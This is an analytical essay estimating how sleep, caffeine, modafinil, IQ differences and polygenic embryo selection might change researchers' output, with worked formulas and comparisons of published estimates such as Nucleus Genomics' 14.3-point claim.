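Researchers with deadlines are more likely to sleep for four hours than not at all. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (Wüst, Capdevila and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 studies in which people had two to six hours to sleep on a single night. The next day they felt about 1 standard deviation sleepier. On tests of sustained attention, their reactions were slower by 0.51 standard deviations and their lapses increased by 0.49. The two attention effects each convert to between 7 and 8 nominal points, about two-thirds of the loss after a night without sleep.

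The analysis found no significant effect on working memory, inhibition, choosing quickly between responses, or the speed of simple mental work. ESRS, the European Sleep Research Society, cautions that fewer studies covered these more complex tasks. AJMC (2024), a medical news outlet, reports that the researchers acknowledged low statistical power and a bias towards slower reaction times. The analysis could therefore have missed a modest loss. *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention* found that a single night with three hours in bed did impair working memory and inhibition, but not task switching.

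The evidence on memory is better. Crowley and colleagues combined 125 results from 1,234 people and found that sleeping 3 to 6.5 hours instead of 7 to 11 impaired memory formation by 0.29 standard deviations (interval 0.13 to 0.44), or 4.4 points by the simple rule. A researcher who sleeps this little remembers less of what they read the day before or the day after, and catching up on sleep later may not bring it back.

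Ordinary sleep loss also complicates trials of enhancers. If some of the supposedly rested volunteers in a drug trial slept badly the night before, part of the drug's benefit may come from relieving their tiredness. According to the paper on the three-hour experiment, modest, unintended sleep loss could also keep participants' scores below what they would achieve when fully rested.

### Caffeine and modafinil in tired people

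Adenosine builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes people sleepy. Caffeine blocks the receptors that adenosine acts on, so it has more adenosine to counteract in someone who has been awake all night. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven randomized trials in sleep-deprived military personnel, nearly all of them men. Some were special forces soldiers on overnight operations. Others were US Navy SEAL trainees in "Hell Week", who had been awake for about 72 hours and were also cold, wet and under great stress. Compared with a placebo, caffeine improved vigilance and speed of response by 0.73 standard deviations, complex cognition by 0.54, and military tasks such as shooting and obstacle courses by 0.45.

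By the simple rule, 0.73 is 11 IQ points. But the people on placebo were just as tired as the people on caffeine. Suppose a vigilance test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 among rested people, and combine the caffeine result with the loss that Lim and Dinges found:

| Condition | Average vigilance score |
|---|---|
| Normal sleep | 100 |
| No sleep, placebo | 88.6 |
| No sleep, caffeine | 99.5 |

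Caffeine adds 11 points compared with the placebo, but the person scores half a point less than after sleeping. The calculation combines studies with different tests and amounts of sleep loss, so the near-perfect recovery is partly a coincidence. Still, it shows that the same dose can look powerful or useless depending on whether it is compared with the placebo or with sleep.

A rested person has no such deficit for caffeine to remove, although the trials described earlier found that it can still improve speed and attention. The difference between sleepy and rested people is clearer for modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness but which did not significantly improve sustained attention in rested adults.

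The military figure for complex cognition, a gain of 0.54 from caffeine, is probably not comparable with the older meta-analysis, in which sleepless people lost only 0.13 on reasoning. If the two were comparable, caffeine would leave sleepless people reasoning better than they do when rested. The mismatch probably arises because several of the military outcomes were times, such as how long people took to answer logic questions correctly, and because the soldiers had often gone much more than one night without sleep.

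The interval around the vigilance result, 0.50 to 0.96, is probably too narrow as well. The analysis seems to treat several scores from the same men as separate evidence, the mistake Citherlet identified in the creatine research. Two of the seven trials may also have tested the same people, since each had 20 men with the same average age, who took the same doses at the same times of night.

*Effects of acute caffeine consumption following sleep loss* (Irwin, Khalesi and colleagues, 2019), a larger analysis, points in the same direction. It drew on 45 publications, in which people had been awake for 31 hours on average and had taken about 340 milligrams of caffeine. Accuracy on attention tests improved by 0.68. Executive function, which included logical reasoning, planning puzzles and backward digit span, improved by 0.35. All of these gains are relative to tired people on a placebo.

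Fewer studies compare people's scores when tired with their own scores when rested. In *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept 14 young men awake for 36 hours on two occasions, three weeks apart. The men took 400 milligrams of caffeine on one occasion and 400 milligrams of modafinil on the other, then did a 2-back task with geometric shapes. They did about as well on caffeine as they had when rested, and were more accurate on modafinil than when rested.

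Practice and time of day may have contributed to the men scoring above their rested level on modafinil after a sleepless night. They always took the rested test first, so practice could have improved their later scores. They also took the rested test at 8 in the morning and the later one at 8 in the evening, when many people are more alert. Without a placebo session, the experiment can't separate these influences from the drug's effect or establish how much the men's scores would have fallen without a drug. Modafinil did better than caffeine in this small group, but that doesn't show that it can replace sleep, let alone raise people above their rested ability.

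### Short of sleep on one day in four

Suppose a researcher sleeps about four hours on one night in four, and well on the others. Full sleep every night would add, on average over the year,

average gain = (share of days affected) × (loss on an affected day)

The estimates below assume that each short night affects only the next day, that one good night fully restores the researcher, that short nights are spread evenly over working days and days off, and that the researcher does not already make up part of the loss with coffee. There is no good pooled figure for reasoning after a short night, so the first three rows use the loss after a night with no sleep, which is probably too high.

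| Measure | Loss on an affected day | Average gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, central estimate | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning, upper end of the interval | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten-subtest IQ battery | 5 | 1.2 |
| Attention lapses after a short night (nominal points) | 7.3 | 1.8 |

A fair estimate of the gain in reasoning is about half an IQ point, and perhaps less. The 1.8 points in the last row measure alertness rather than reasoning, though that row is the one most likely to be cited in an argument for sleeping more. If the researcher were short of sleep on one day in ten, every figure would fall by three-fifths, and for someone who already sleeps well they would all be zero. Several short nights in a row could impair performance more than this calculation assumes, and estimating that effect would require studies of long-term sleep habits.

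The benefit of better sleep could be larger in hours of useful work than in IQ points, depending on why the researcher slept badly. A researcher might normally do 6 useful hours a day, but sleep badly before one day in four and get 20% less done per hour on those days. If noise or insomnia caused the short nights, each bad day yields the equivalent of 4.8 normal hours, and sleeping well would raise average output from 5.7 to 6 hours a day, or about 5%. But if the researcher stayed up to work and gained one extra useful hour, each bad day yields 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 hours, and full sleep adds less than 2%. If tiredness cut output per hour by only 10%, staying up would produce slightly more work than sleeping. The break-even point is a loss of one-seventh, or about 14%. These percentages are invented, because the sleep experiments measured test scores rather than research, and the calculation counts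 an hour spent making an unnoticed mistake as merely a less productive hour.

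## From IQ points to research output

Researchers differ far more in output than in IQ. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes 259 people whom a Duke University talent search had placed in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. About three decades later, 91% had no patents, while one had 43.

When output is this uneven, it is easier to describe a gain in ability as a factor than as a number of papers. A gain that multiplies output by 1.5 adds one paper for someone who would have written 2 and twenty for someone who would have written 40. On a logarithmic scale the two increases are equal. A simple model is therefore

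change in log output = β × (IQ gain / 15)

or, equivalently,

new output / old output = e^(β × IQ gain / 15)

The slope, β, is the change in the natural logarithm of output for each additional standard deviation (15 points) of IQ. If β is 0.3, an extra 15 points multiplies output by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

| IQ gain | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | +1.3% | +4.1% | +6.9% | +9.8% |
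| 15 points | × 1.11 | × 1.35 | × 1.65 | × 2.01 |
| 30 points | × 1.22 | × 1.82 | × 2.72 | × 4.06 |

The stimulant trials support a gain of at most about two IQ points, which would raise a researcher's output by roughly 4% at a slope of 0.3 and 10% at a slope of 0.7. A 30-point gain, from 130 to 160, would multiply output by 1.8 at the lower slope and 4.1 at the higher one. The choice of slope therefore changes the estimate by 6% of one researcher's output for the small gain and by more than 200% for the large one.

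Nobody has given researchers extra IQ points and counted their papers. Estimates of β come from comparing people who already differ in ability.

### Mathematically precocious children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted Americans since the 1970s. Tests designed for 13-year-olds can't distinguish between children in the top 1%, because nearly all of them score close to the maximum. The study therefore used scores from the SAT, a university entrance exam designed for older students.

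Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1% of ability into four groups by their SAT scores at 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent or a scientific publication. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, where about 1% of people have a patent. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops mattering. They think earlier researchers believed in a threshold because their tests were too easy or their samples too small to show differences at the top.

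Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 participants in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*. Among people whose highest degree was at the same level, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their maths score at 13. This suggests that longer education was not the only reason the most able children published more. Comparing people with the same level of degree is also closer to the situation of working researchers, who already have their degrees.

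These comparisons don't give a slope directly, but the study's most gifted members allow a rough one. Of 320 participants in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. In the ordinary top-1% groups, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. On a bell curve, the average member of the top 1% is 2.67 standard deviations above the population average, and the average member of the top 1 in 10,000 is 3.96 above it. The gap is 1.29 standard deviations, or 19 IQ points, so

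slope = ln(7.5 / 4.1) / 1.29 = 0.47

This estimate depends heavily on which group is used. In the Duke group, which was just as highly selected, only 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university, and the same calculation gives a slope of 0.04. Combining the two groups gives 6.1% and a slope of 0.30. All three slopes are too low, because the top groups had about ten years less to earn tenure than the ordinary top 1%.

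A larger problem is that tenure is a threshold, and a small rise in average output can greatly increase the number of people above a high threshold. Suppose log output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so that someone at the 84th percentile produces 2.7 times as much as the median researcher. A rise of only 0.30 in average log output then lifts the share above the threshold from 4.1% to 7.5%. Dividing 0.30 by the 1.29 standard deviations of IQ gives a β of 0.23 instead of 0.47. If output is more unequal than this, β is proportionally higher.

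Using a single slope also assumes that all IQ points are alike. For 563 participants, the study had spatial ability scores as well as maths and verbal scores. By age 48, 160 of them had published or patented something. Those with patents tended to be stronger spatially than verbally, those who had published in the humanities or social sciences tended to be stronger verbally than spatially, and those who had published in science or mathematics tended to be high on all three. A treatment that raised only verbal ability might therefore do little for an engineer's output, even if it raised the engineer's IQ score.

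### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Each country sends up to six school pupils to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they attempt six hard problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematics doctorates, papers and citations up to 2015. Their average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

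Adjusted for country and year, each extra Olympiad point was associated with 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. A standard deviation of Olympiad score is 11 points, so the slopes per standard deviation are 0.29 for papers and 0.47 for citations. Points on harder problems predicted later success better than points on easier ones.

However, the contestants' IQs probably vary much less than the population's, so a standard deviation of Olympiad score does not correspond to 15 IQ points. If it corresponded to 7.5 IQ points and nothing else, the slopes would double to 0.57 and 0.95. But scores also reflect training, a specific talent for mathematics and luck on the day, so attributing the whole relationship to IQ repeats the mistake of dividing a drug's effect by a test's *g* loading. The original figures of 0.29 and 0.47 seem a reasonable compromise, though the true values could be much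 lower or higher.

Much of the slope probably arises because higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and Agarwal and Gaule included everyone, even people with no papers, by taking the logarithm of papers plus one. A standard deviation of score raised the chance of a doctorate by 11 percentage points. Suppose a typical contestant with a doctorate published nine papers and the others none. The extra doctorates alone would then add 0.11 × ln(10) = 0.25 to average log output, which is most of the 0.29 slope. A researcher who takes a pill has already entered the field, so the pill can't raise their output this way.

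Talent still matters among people with doctorates. Mathematicians who had won Olympiad gold medals produced more on average than those who had won silver or bronze, and all three groups did better than the average graduate of a top-ten mathematics department. The published averages aren't enough to estimate how much output rises with talent, because mathematicians who never competed have no Olympiad scores.

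Opportunity had a large effect too. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer papers and 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. By the slopes above, each gap is equivalent to 13 Olympiad points, or more than a standard deviation of talent. Agarwal and Gaule also suggest that a high score might itself help, by building confidence or helping contestants get into a better university.

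Solving Olympiad problems differs from research in ways that matter for alignment. Contestants know that each problem has a solution, and they have a few hours to find it alone. The mathematician Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, avoided such problems in his teaching because they were artificial and needed clever tricks. He thought serious young mathematicians would lose nothing by ignoring the competition.

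### Ability and job performance

Employers have much larger datasets than historians of mathematics do. Psychologists call the correlation between a hiring test and later job performance the test's validity. If output follows a bell curve, a person whose ability is one standard deviation higher should produce more by

validity × (standard deviation of output between workers)

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found that workers' output varies more in complex jobs than in simple ones. *How good are the best?*, a blog post relaying a summary of their results, reports that the top tenth of workers in complex jobs produce 80% more than average. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation of output is about 0.8/1.755 = 46% of the average.

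The validity is disputed. For decades the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022).

They objected to a correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees will have similar scores, and the correlation between score and performance will be weaker among them than among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that the size of the adjustment usually came from studies that tested applicants and followed those who were hired. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees, whom the firm had almost never chosen by that test. The range of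 their scores was usually much less restricted, so the usual adjustment was far too large.

More recent data give even lower estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a validity of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, however, defends correcting studies of existing employees and denies that the validity of cognitive ability is much lower than previously thought. The new averages also combine simple and complex jobs, and ability may matter more in the complex ones.

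| Estimate | Validity | Extra output per SD of ability | β | β if log output has an SD of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 23% | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 14% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The last column replaces the spread of output in complex jobs with the wider spread assumed earlier for researchers. The slope then equals the correlation. The difference in spread may explain why the job figures look so much lower than those from mathematics. Ability could predict output about equally well in both, but output varies more in research.

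The job studies are also limited as a guide to research because most of them measure performance by supervisors' ratings. A supervisor can easily recognize a careful, reliable employee but may not be able to tell which of two people produced the more important idea.

### Would one person's gain follow the same slope?

Someone who scores higher than a colleague may also work harder or have had better teachers. Suppose drive raises log output by γ per standard deviation and has a correlation of ρ with ability. A study that doesn't measure drive will then find

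observed slope = β + γρ

If β is 0.3, γ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.3, the observed slope is 0.48. A treatment that raised ability without changing drive would have a slope of only β, or 0.3.

Among working researchers, the error can go in the opposite direction. Agarwal and Gaule mention reports that physicists with doctorates have an average IQ of around 140, so selection is severe. Universities also select for drive, so a person of middling ability may get in through exceptional drive, while an exceptionally able person may get in with less. Among those admitted, ability and drive can therefore be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the population. With a ρ of −0.3, the observed slope would be 0.12, even though β is still 0.3. Selection on ability alone would be less of a problem, because it weakens the correlation between ability and output but doesn't change the slope.

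Agarwal and Gaule cite work by Aghion and colleagues, who linked Finnish men's scores on an army intelligence test to patents and found a significant but fairly weak relationship. Comparing brothers in the same data removes some of the confounding and suggests that ability matters more than the family background they share. But brothers can still differ in drive, and becoming an inventor again depends partly on which career someone enters.

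The more serious difficulty is that the precocious-youth study measured ability at 13 and output decades later, so any slope from it includes the effects of the better courses, universities and colleagues that participants gained in between because of their ability. A 35-year-old who gains 15 points this year has missed the advantages those points would have brought earlier.

Suppose the slope between people is 0.4, and half of it comes from thinking better now and half from accumulated advantages. A 15-point gain would multiply the 35-year-old's output by e^0.2 = 1.22 at first. The multiplier would approach e^0.4 = 1.49 only over many years, as the person learned things that had previously been too hard and found better collaborators. The even split is a guess. The nearest thing to a direct test would be a study of whether IQ points gained through education improve people's work, and Ritchie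 and Tucker-Drob knew of none.

The slope could instead be steeper for established researchers, who already have knowledge, funding and a team, and may lack only ability. Extra ability might then raise their output more than it would for a gifted teenager who has yet to learn calculus. This would apply mainly to people whose work is limited by the difficulty of the ideas. Someone who spends most of the week waiting for experiments or applying for grants would gain less.

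A slope of about 0.3 seems a fair central guess for differences between researchers, with 0.1 and 0.7 as low and high cases. For an IQ gain in adulthood, 0.15 may be more accurate over the first few years. At a slope of 0.15, a gain of 2 IQ points adds 2% to output and a gain of 30 points adds 35%.

### Is each further point worth more at the top?

Benson-Tilsen argues for strong amplification partly on the grounds that raising IQ from 130 to 160 is worth much more than raising it from 100 to 130.

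The log model already implies a version of this, because each 30-point step multiplies output by the same factor and the second step starts from a higher base. If output at an IQ of 100 is 1, a slope (β) of 0.3 gives 1.8 at 130 and 3.3 at 160, so the second step adds 1.8 times as much as the first. A slope of 0.7 gives 4.1 and 16.4, and the second step adds four times as much. Benson-Tilsen could therefore be right even if β is the same for everyone. A stronger claim would be that β itself rises with IQ.

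Agarwal and Gaule's most striking result seems to support the stronger claim. Olympiad gold medalists with doctorates were fifty times as likely as graduates of top-ten departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The gap in their output of ordinary papers was much smaller. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that talent may matter even more for exceptional research than for routine work.

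But rare achievements would show larger gaps even if β were constant. Suppose the average log output of two groups of mathematicians differs by half a standard deviation. If half of the weaker group reaches some level of output, 69% of the stronger group does, a ratio of 1.4. If only 1 in 1,000 of the weaker group reaches it, the ratio is 4.8, and if only one in a million does, the ratio is about 10.

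The Olympiad data can be used to check whether this is enough. If achievement follows a bell curve and each honour goes to everyone above some bar, the share who receive it rises, per standard deviation of score, by the correlation between score and achievement times the height of the bell curve at the bar.

| Outcome | Share of contestants | Increase per SD of score | Relative increase | Implied correlation |
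|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 11 percentage points | 50% | 0.37 |
| Invited speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 1.1 percentage points | 110% | 0.41 |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.33 percentage points | 165% | 0.52 |

The relative increase more than triples from the top row to the bottom, but the implied correlation rises only a little. The last correlation is based on about nine medalists and rounded numbers, so it could easily be nearer 0.4. A constant effect of talent explains most of the pattern, and the evidence that β rises within this group is weak at best.

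Evidence from lower on the IQ scale is harder to interpret. The slopes are lower for ordinary jobs than for mathematics, as increasing returns would predict, but output is also measured differently in those jobs. A proper comparison would need people with IQs of 100, 130 and 160 doing the same research, and very few people with an IQ of 100 do research in mathematics. The precocious-youth results are evidence against a ceiling on the benefits of ability, but they don't show increasing returns. The tenure figures from the Duke group are weak evidence that the benefit can be small even in the top 1 in 10,000.

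### A 1% gain for ten million scientists

In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that small cognitive gains could add up to a large effect across many scientists. He imagines a safe, cheap drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1%. No individual would notice much. But if all the world's 10 million scientists benefited, the inventor would speed up science by "roughly the same amount as adding 100,000 new scientists". A later version, 80,000 Hours' *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), changes "roughly" to "at least" and adds that the effect is probably much greater.

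Bostrom multiplies 10 million scientists by 1%. This treats 1% more cognitive performance as 1% more output, but a percentage gain in cognitive performance is hard to interpret, because IQ is a kind of ranking and has no true zero. Starting from output avoids the problem. A 1% increase in output takes half an IQ point at a slope of 0.3, or a fifth of a point at 0.7. At those slopes, a drug that gave every scientist 2 points would be equivalent to adding between 400,000 and a million scientists. Bostrom's 1% is therefore a modest assumption if the drug works on *g* and everyone takes it.

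The argument also assumes that output adds up across people, so that a million scientists who each do 1% more achieve as much as 10,000 additional scientists. But scientists duplicate each other's work and compete for the same equipment, so 1% more effort may yield only half a percent more progress. This part of the problem doesn't affect the comparison between the drug and the new scientists, because it reduces the gains from both.

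Slopes based on tenure, prizes or places in leading journals will exaggerate the gain when a whole field improves, because researchers compete for a limited number of them. If a drug makes one researcher more likely to get tenure, part of the benefit may come at a colleague's expense. When everyone takes the drug, the number of tenured posts stays the same. Agarwal and Gaule describe research by Borjas and Doran on the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991 and displaced some Americans. Slopes based on proofs or inventions should exaggerate the gain less.

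Bostrom's comparison counts scientists as interchangeable units, an assumption that fails badly where a problem is too hard for most of the people working on it. Ten thousand average physicists could probably not have done Einstein's work in 1915. Conversely, the drug might bring a difficult theory within reach of someone who had been just short of it. The comparison also gives much smaller numbers in a small field. If 1,000 people worked on alignment, a 1% gain for all of them would equal ten extra researchers, and hiring ten people might cost a funder less.

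### Why alignment is a hard case

The slopes above depend heavily on what counts as output. In the Olympiad data, scoring one standard deviation higher is associated with increases of 0.29 in log papers and 0.47 in log citations, and with more than double the chance of receiving the highest honours. Without an agreed measure of progress in alignment, we can't tell which of these slopes applies.

The choice would matter less if alignment needed a large volume of ordinary work, such as experiments on existing models that other researchers can repeat. Then a count of completed experiments would be an adequate measure, and 2 IQ points would add a few percent. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a few insights to matter far more than the volume of work. Suppose only one researcher-year in a thousand is good enough to produce a decisive insight, with β still at 0.3 and the standard deviation of log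 output still at 1. A gain of 2 points then raises ordinary output by 4% and the frequency of such years by 14%. A gain of 30 points multiplies ordinary output by 1.8 and the frequency of such years by 6.4.

| Gain | Ordinary output | Years above a 1-in-1,000 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | +4% | +14% |
| 30 points | × 1.8 | × 6.4 |

If the bar is higher, the multipliers are larger, but they also depend more on the bell curve holding where there are almost no researchers to check it against. If no one now alive could reach the insight, there is no current frequency to multiply.

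Mathematics is also an unusually good field for measuring a slope, because other mathematicians can check a proof, so papers and prizes mostly go to people who were right. In alignment, where convincing mistakes may go unnoticed, more intelligent researchers might get more citations partly because they are more persuasive, and a researcher who measured output by citations would count that as progress.

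## Projected gains from embryo selection

Embryo selection affects which child is born, without altering any DNA, so any gain would be present from the start of life, unlike gains from drugs, training or sleep. In in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic fertilizes several eggs and grows the embryos for a few days. If the parents want to select for intelligence, the clinic removes a few cells from each embryo, and a company reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, and the clinic transfers it to the uterus.

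A typical IVF cycle produces three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five, according to *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019). *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, scores up to 20 embryos for about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF. Companies have offered selection for intelligence for only a few years and the children are still very young, so all the projected gains come from mathematical models.

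### The best of ten embryos

The models use the same formula. Each embryo inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so a couple's embryos have scores that vary around the parents' average. If couples pair up at random, the variance among one couple's embryos is half the population's, so the standard deviation is √½, or about 0.71, times the population's.

An embryo whose score is one population standard deviation higher has an expected IQ 15 × *r* points higher. Here *r* is the correlation between score and IQ that comes from the variants' direct effects on the child. The predicted IQs of a couple's embryos then have a standard deviation of 15 × *r* × √½. Finally, the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies some number of standard deviations above the average, E(*n*), which statisticians have tabulated. Multiplying these gives

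expected gain = E(*n*) × 15 × *r* × √½

For ten embryos, E(*n*) is 1.54. If the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ (*r*² = 0.05), *r* is 0.224 and the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224 × 0.71 = 3.7 points. An *r*² of 0.10 gives 5.2 points and an *r*² of 0.16 gives 6.5. The gain is proportional to *r*, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance.

The table compares the formula's results with figures from *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), a post by GeneSmith, the pseudonymous co-founder of a gene-editing company.

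| Embryos | E(*n*) | *r*² = 0.05 | *r*² = 0.10 | *r*² = 0.16 | GeneSmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 12 |

GeneSmith's figures fit a predictor with an *r*² of about 0.14. The gains level off as the number of embryos grows, because each new embryo helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. The second embryo has a 1 in 2 chance of doing so, the hundred-and-first only 1 in 101. Going from 10 embryos to 500 therefore only doubles the gain.

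GeneSmith measures the gain from the parents' average IQ, but the formula measures it from the couple's average embryo. These baselines differ for parents with high IQs, because their children tend to score closer to the population average than they do. If the heritability of IQ is 0.6 to 0.8, the range that Karavani and colleagues assume, two parents with IQs of 130 should have children who average 118 to 124. Selecting the best of ten embryos would add 6.5 points, bringing the average to roughly 125 to 130, so the selected child would on average be about as intelligent as the parents or slightly less so.

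### Which correlation?

The number of embryos is easy to count, so most of the disagreement is about *r*. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, projected a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. They assumed that the embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an *r*² of 0.50. All of the scores described below have a much lower *r*².

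Karavani and colleagues used an existing polygenic score, which explained 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated each couple's embryos. The best embryo's predicted IQ was about 3 points above average with ten embryos and 2.5 points above with five. With ten embryos, the predicted gain ranged from 1 to 7 points across couples.

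Predictions of height could also be checked against real families, which had ten grown-up children on average. The genetic score for height explained about 25% of the variance in height, far more than any genetic score for IQ explained of the variance in IQ at the time. Even so, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

A score that works well in the population may also work badly among embryos. Researchers build scores mostly by comparing unrelated people. Suppose a variant is more common in families that can afford good schools. It will predict IQ in the population even if it has no effect on the brain, but it won't help predict which of two siblings has the higher IQ, since both grew up in the same family. Embryo selection depends on within-family prediction, meaning how well the score predicts differences between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based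 Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that companies therefore need to validate their scores on siblings.

Two recent sibling studies differ on how much this matters. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, by Lin, Procopio and colleagues, found that about half of the predictive power of scores for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. The share was smaller for height and body mass index. The data came from a British study that followed twins from age 7 to 26, according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*. The gain from selection falls by 29% if a score loses half of the variance it explains, and by 50% if it loses half of its correlation with the trait.

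Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, found a much smaller loss of predictive power within families. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested the company's score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings whose data the company had not used to build it. The score's correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families. An American sample of 736 sibling pairs, aged 9 and 10, gave a similar within-family result. The British within-family correlation implies a gain of 5.8 IQ points from selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos.

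The researchers then corrected for the low reliability of the reasoning test, which has only 13 questions. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.6. Dividing the within-family correlation by the square root of this reliability raises the correlation to 0.46. Combining both samples gives 0.45, which implies a gain of 7.3 points from selecting among ten embryos.

This correction is more defensible than dividing a drug's effect by a test's *g* loading. A drug may improve only the skill that one test measures, whereas genes can't affect random luck on the day, so it is reasonable to remove the luck. What remains could still be a skill specific to that test. However, when general intelligence was estimated from several tests at once, the within-family correlation was 0.44 in both samples. That gives a gain of 7.2 points, so most of the gain would probably be in general intelligence.

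The main weakness is that outsiders can't verify how well the score predicts, because Herasight kept the details of its construction secret. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed those details. Herasight also sells the score, so it has an interest in a high figure.

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev is one of the best-known critics of such projections. Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that the best available polygenic score for IQ explains 4.9% of the variance. In a 2022 study of siblings by Howe and colleagues, common variants explained 14% of the variance in cognitive ability within families. No score based on common variants could explain more, so Gusev calculates that selecting among ten embryos could gain at most about 6 IQ points. Gusev points out that the same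 person's IQ score changes by an average of 8 points between two tests a month apart.

The limit is in dispute. *Sasha Gusev*, a page that collects Astral Codex Ten posts mentioning him, describes a preprint that found an error in the work of Howe and colleagues, who had filled in siblings' missing genetic data with a method designed for unrelated people. According to the preprint, correcting the error eliminates the finding that Gusev relied on.

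Even without that correction, Gusev's and Herasight's estimates are closer than they seem. Before adjusting for test reliability, Herasight's within-family correlation corresponds to an *r*² of 0.13, just below Gusev's limit of 0.14. If the tests Howe and colleagues used were as unreliable as Herasight's, the same adjustment would raise Gusev's limit to 0.23 and the maximum gain to 7.8 points. Gusev and Herasight disagree much more about whether such a gain is worth having than about its size.

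### Nucleus's 14.3 points

In September 2026 Nucleus published a technical paper on new prediction models called Vitruvian. The company tested the models, which use about 7 million genetic variants, on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives the main result as an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. News sites reported the figure in November. Nucleus founder Kian Sadeghi announced on X that the model could "optimize" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026).

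The 14.3 points is the gap between the highest-scoring of ten embryos and the lowest, though a parent could easily take it to mean that the child will be 14 points more intelligent. Parents who don't select get an average embryo, so the gain from selection is the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the average. This is half of the full gap because the bell curve is symmetrical, which puts the lowest of ten on average as far below the middle as the highest is above it. The company's own methodology gives a gain of 7.2 points.

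The formula reproduces these numbers. Radar Digital reports that the model explained about 19% of the variance, so *r* is 0.436. For ten embryos, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scorers is 2 × 1.54 × 15 × 0.436 × 0.71 = 14.3 points. For five, it is 10.8 points, which matches the company's figure. The gain over an average embryo is half that, or 5.4 points. Komando mentions an outside analysis that put this gain at about 5 points.

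| Estimate | *r*² | Published gain from ten embryos | Gain by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 0.50 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 0.043 | about 3 | 3.4 |
| Gusev, upper limit | 0.14 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight's score, uncorrected | 0.13 | – | 5.8 |
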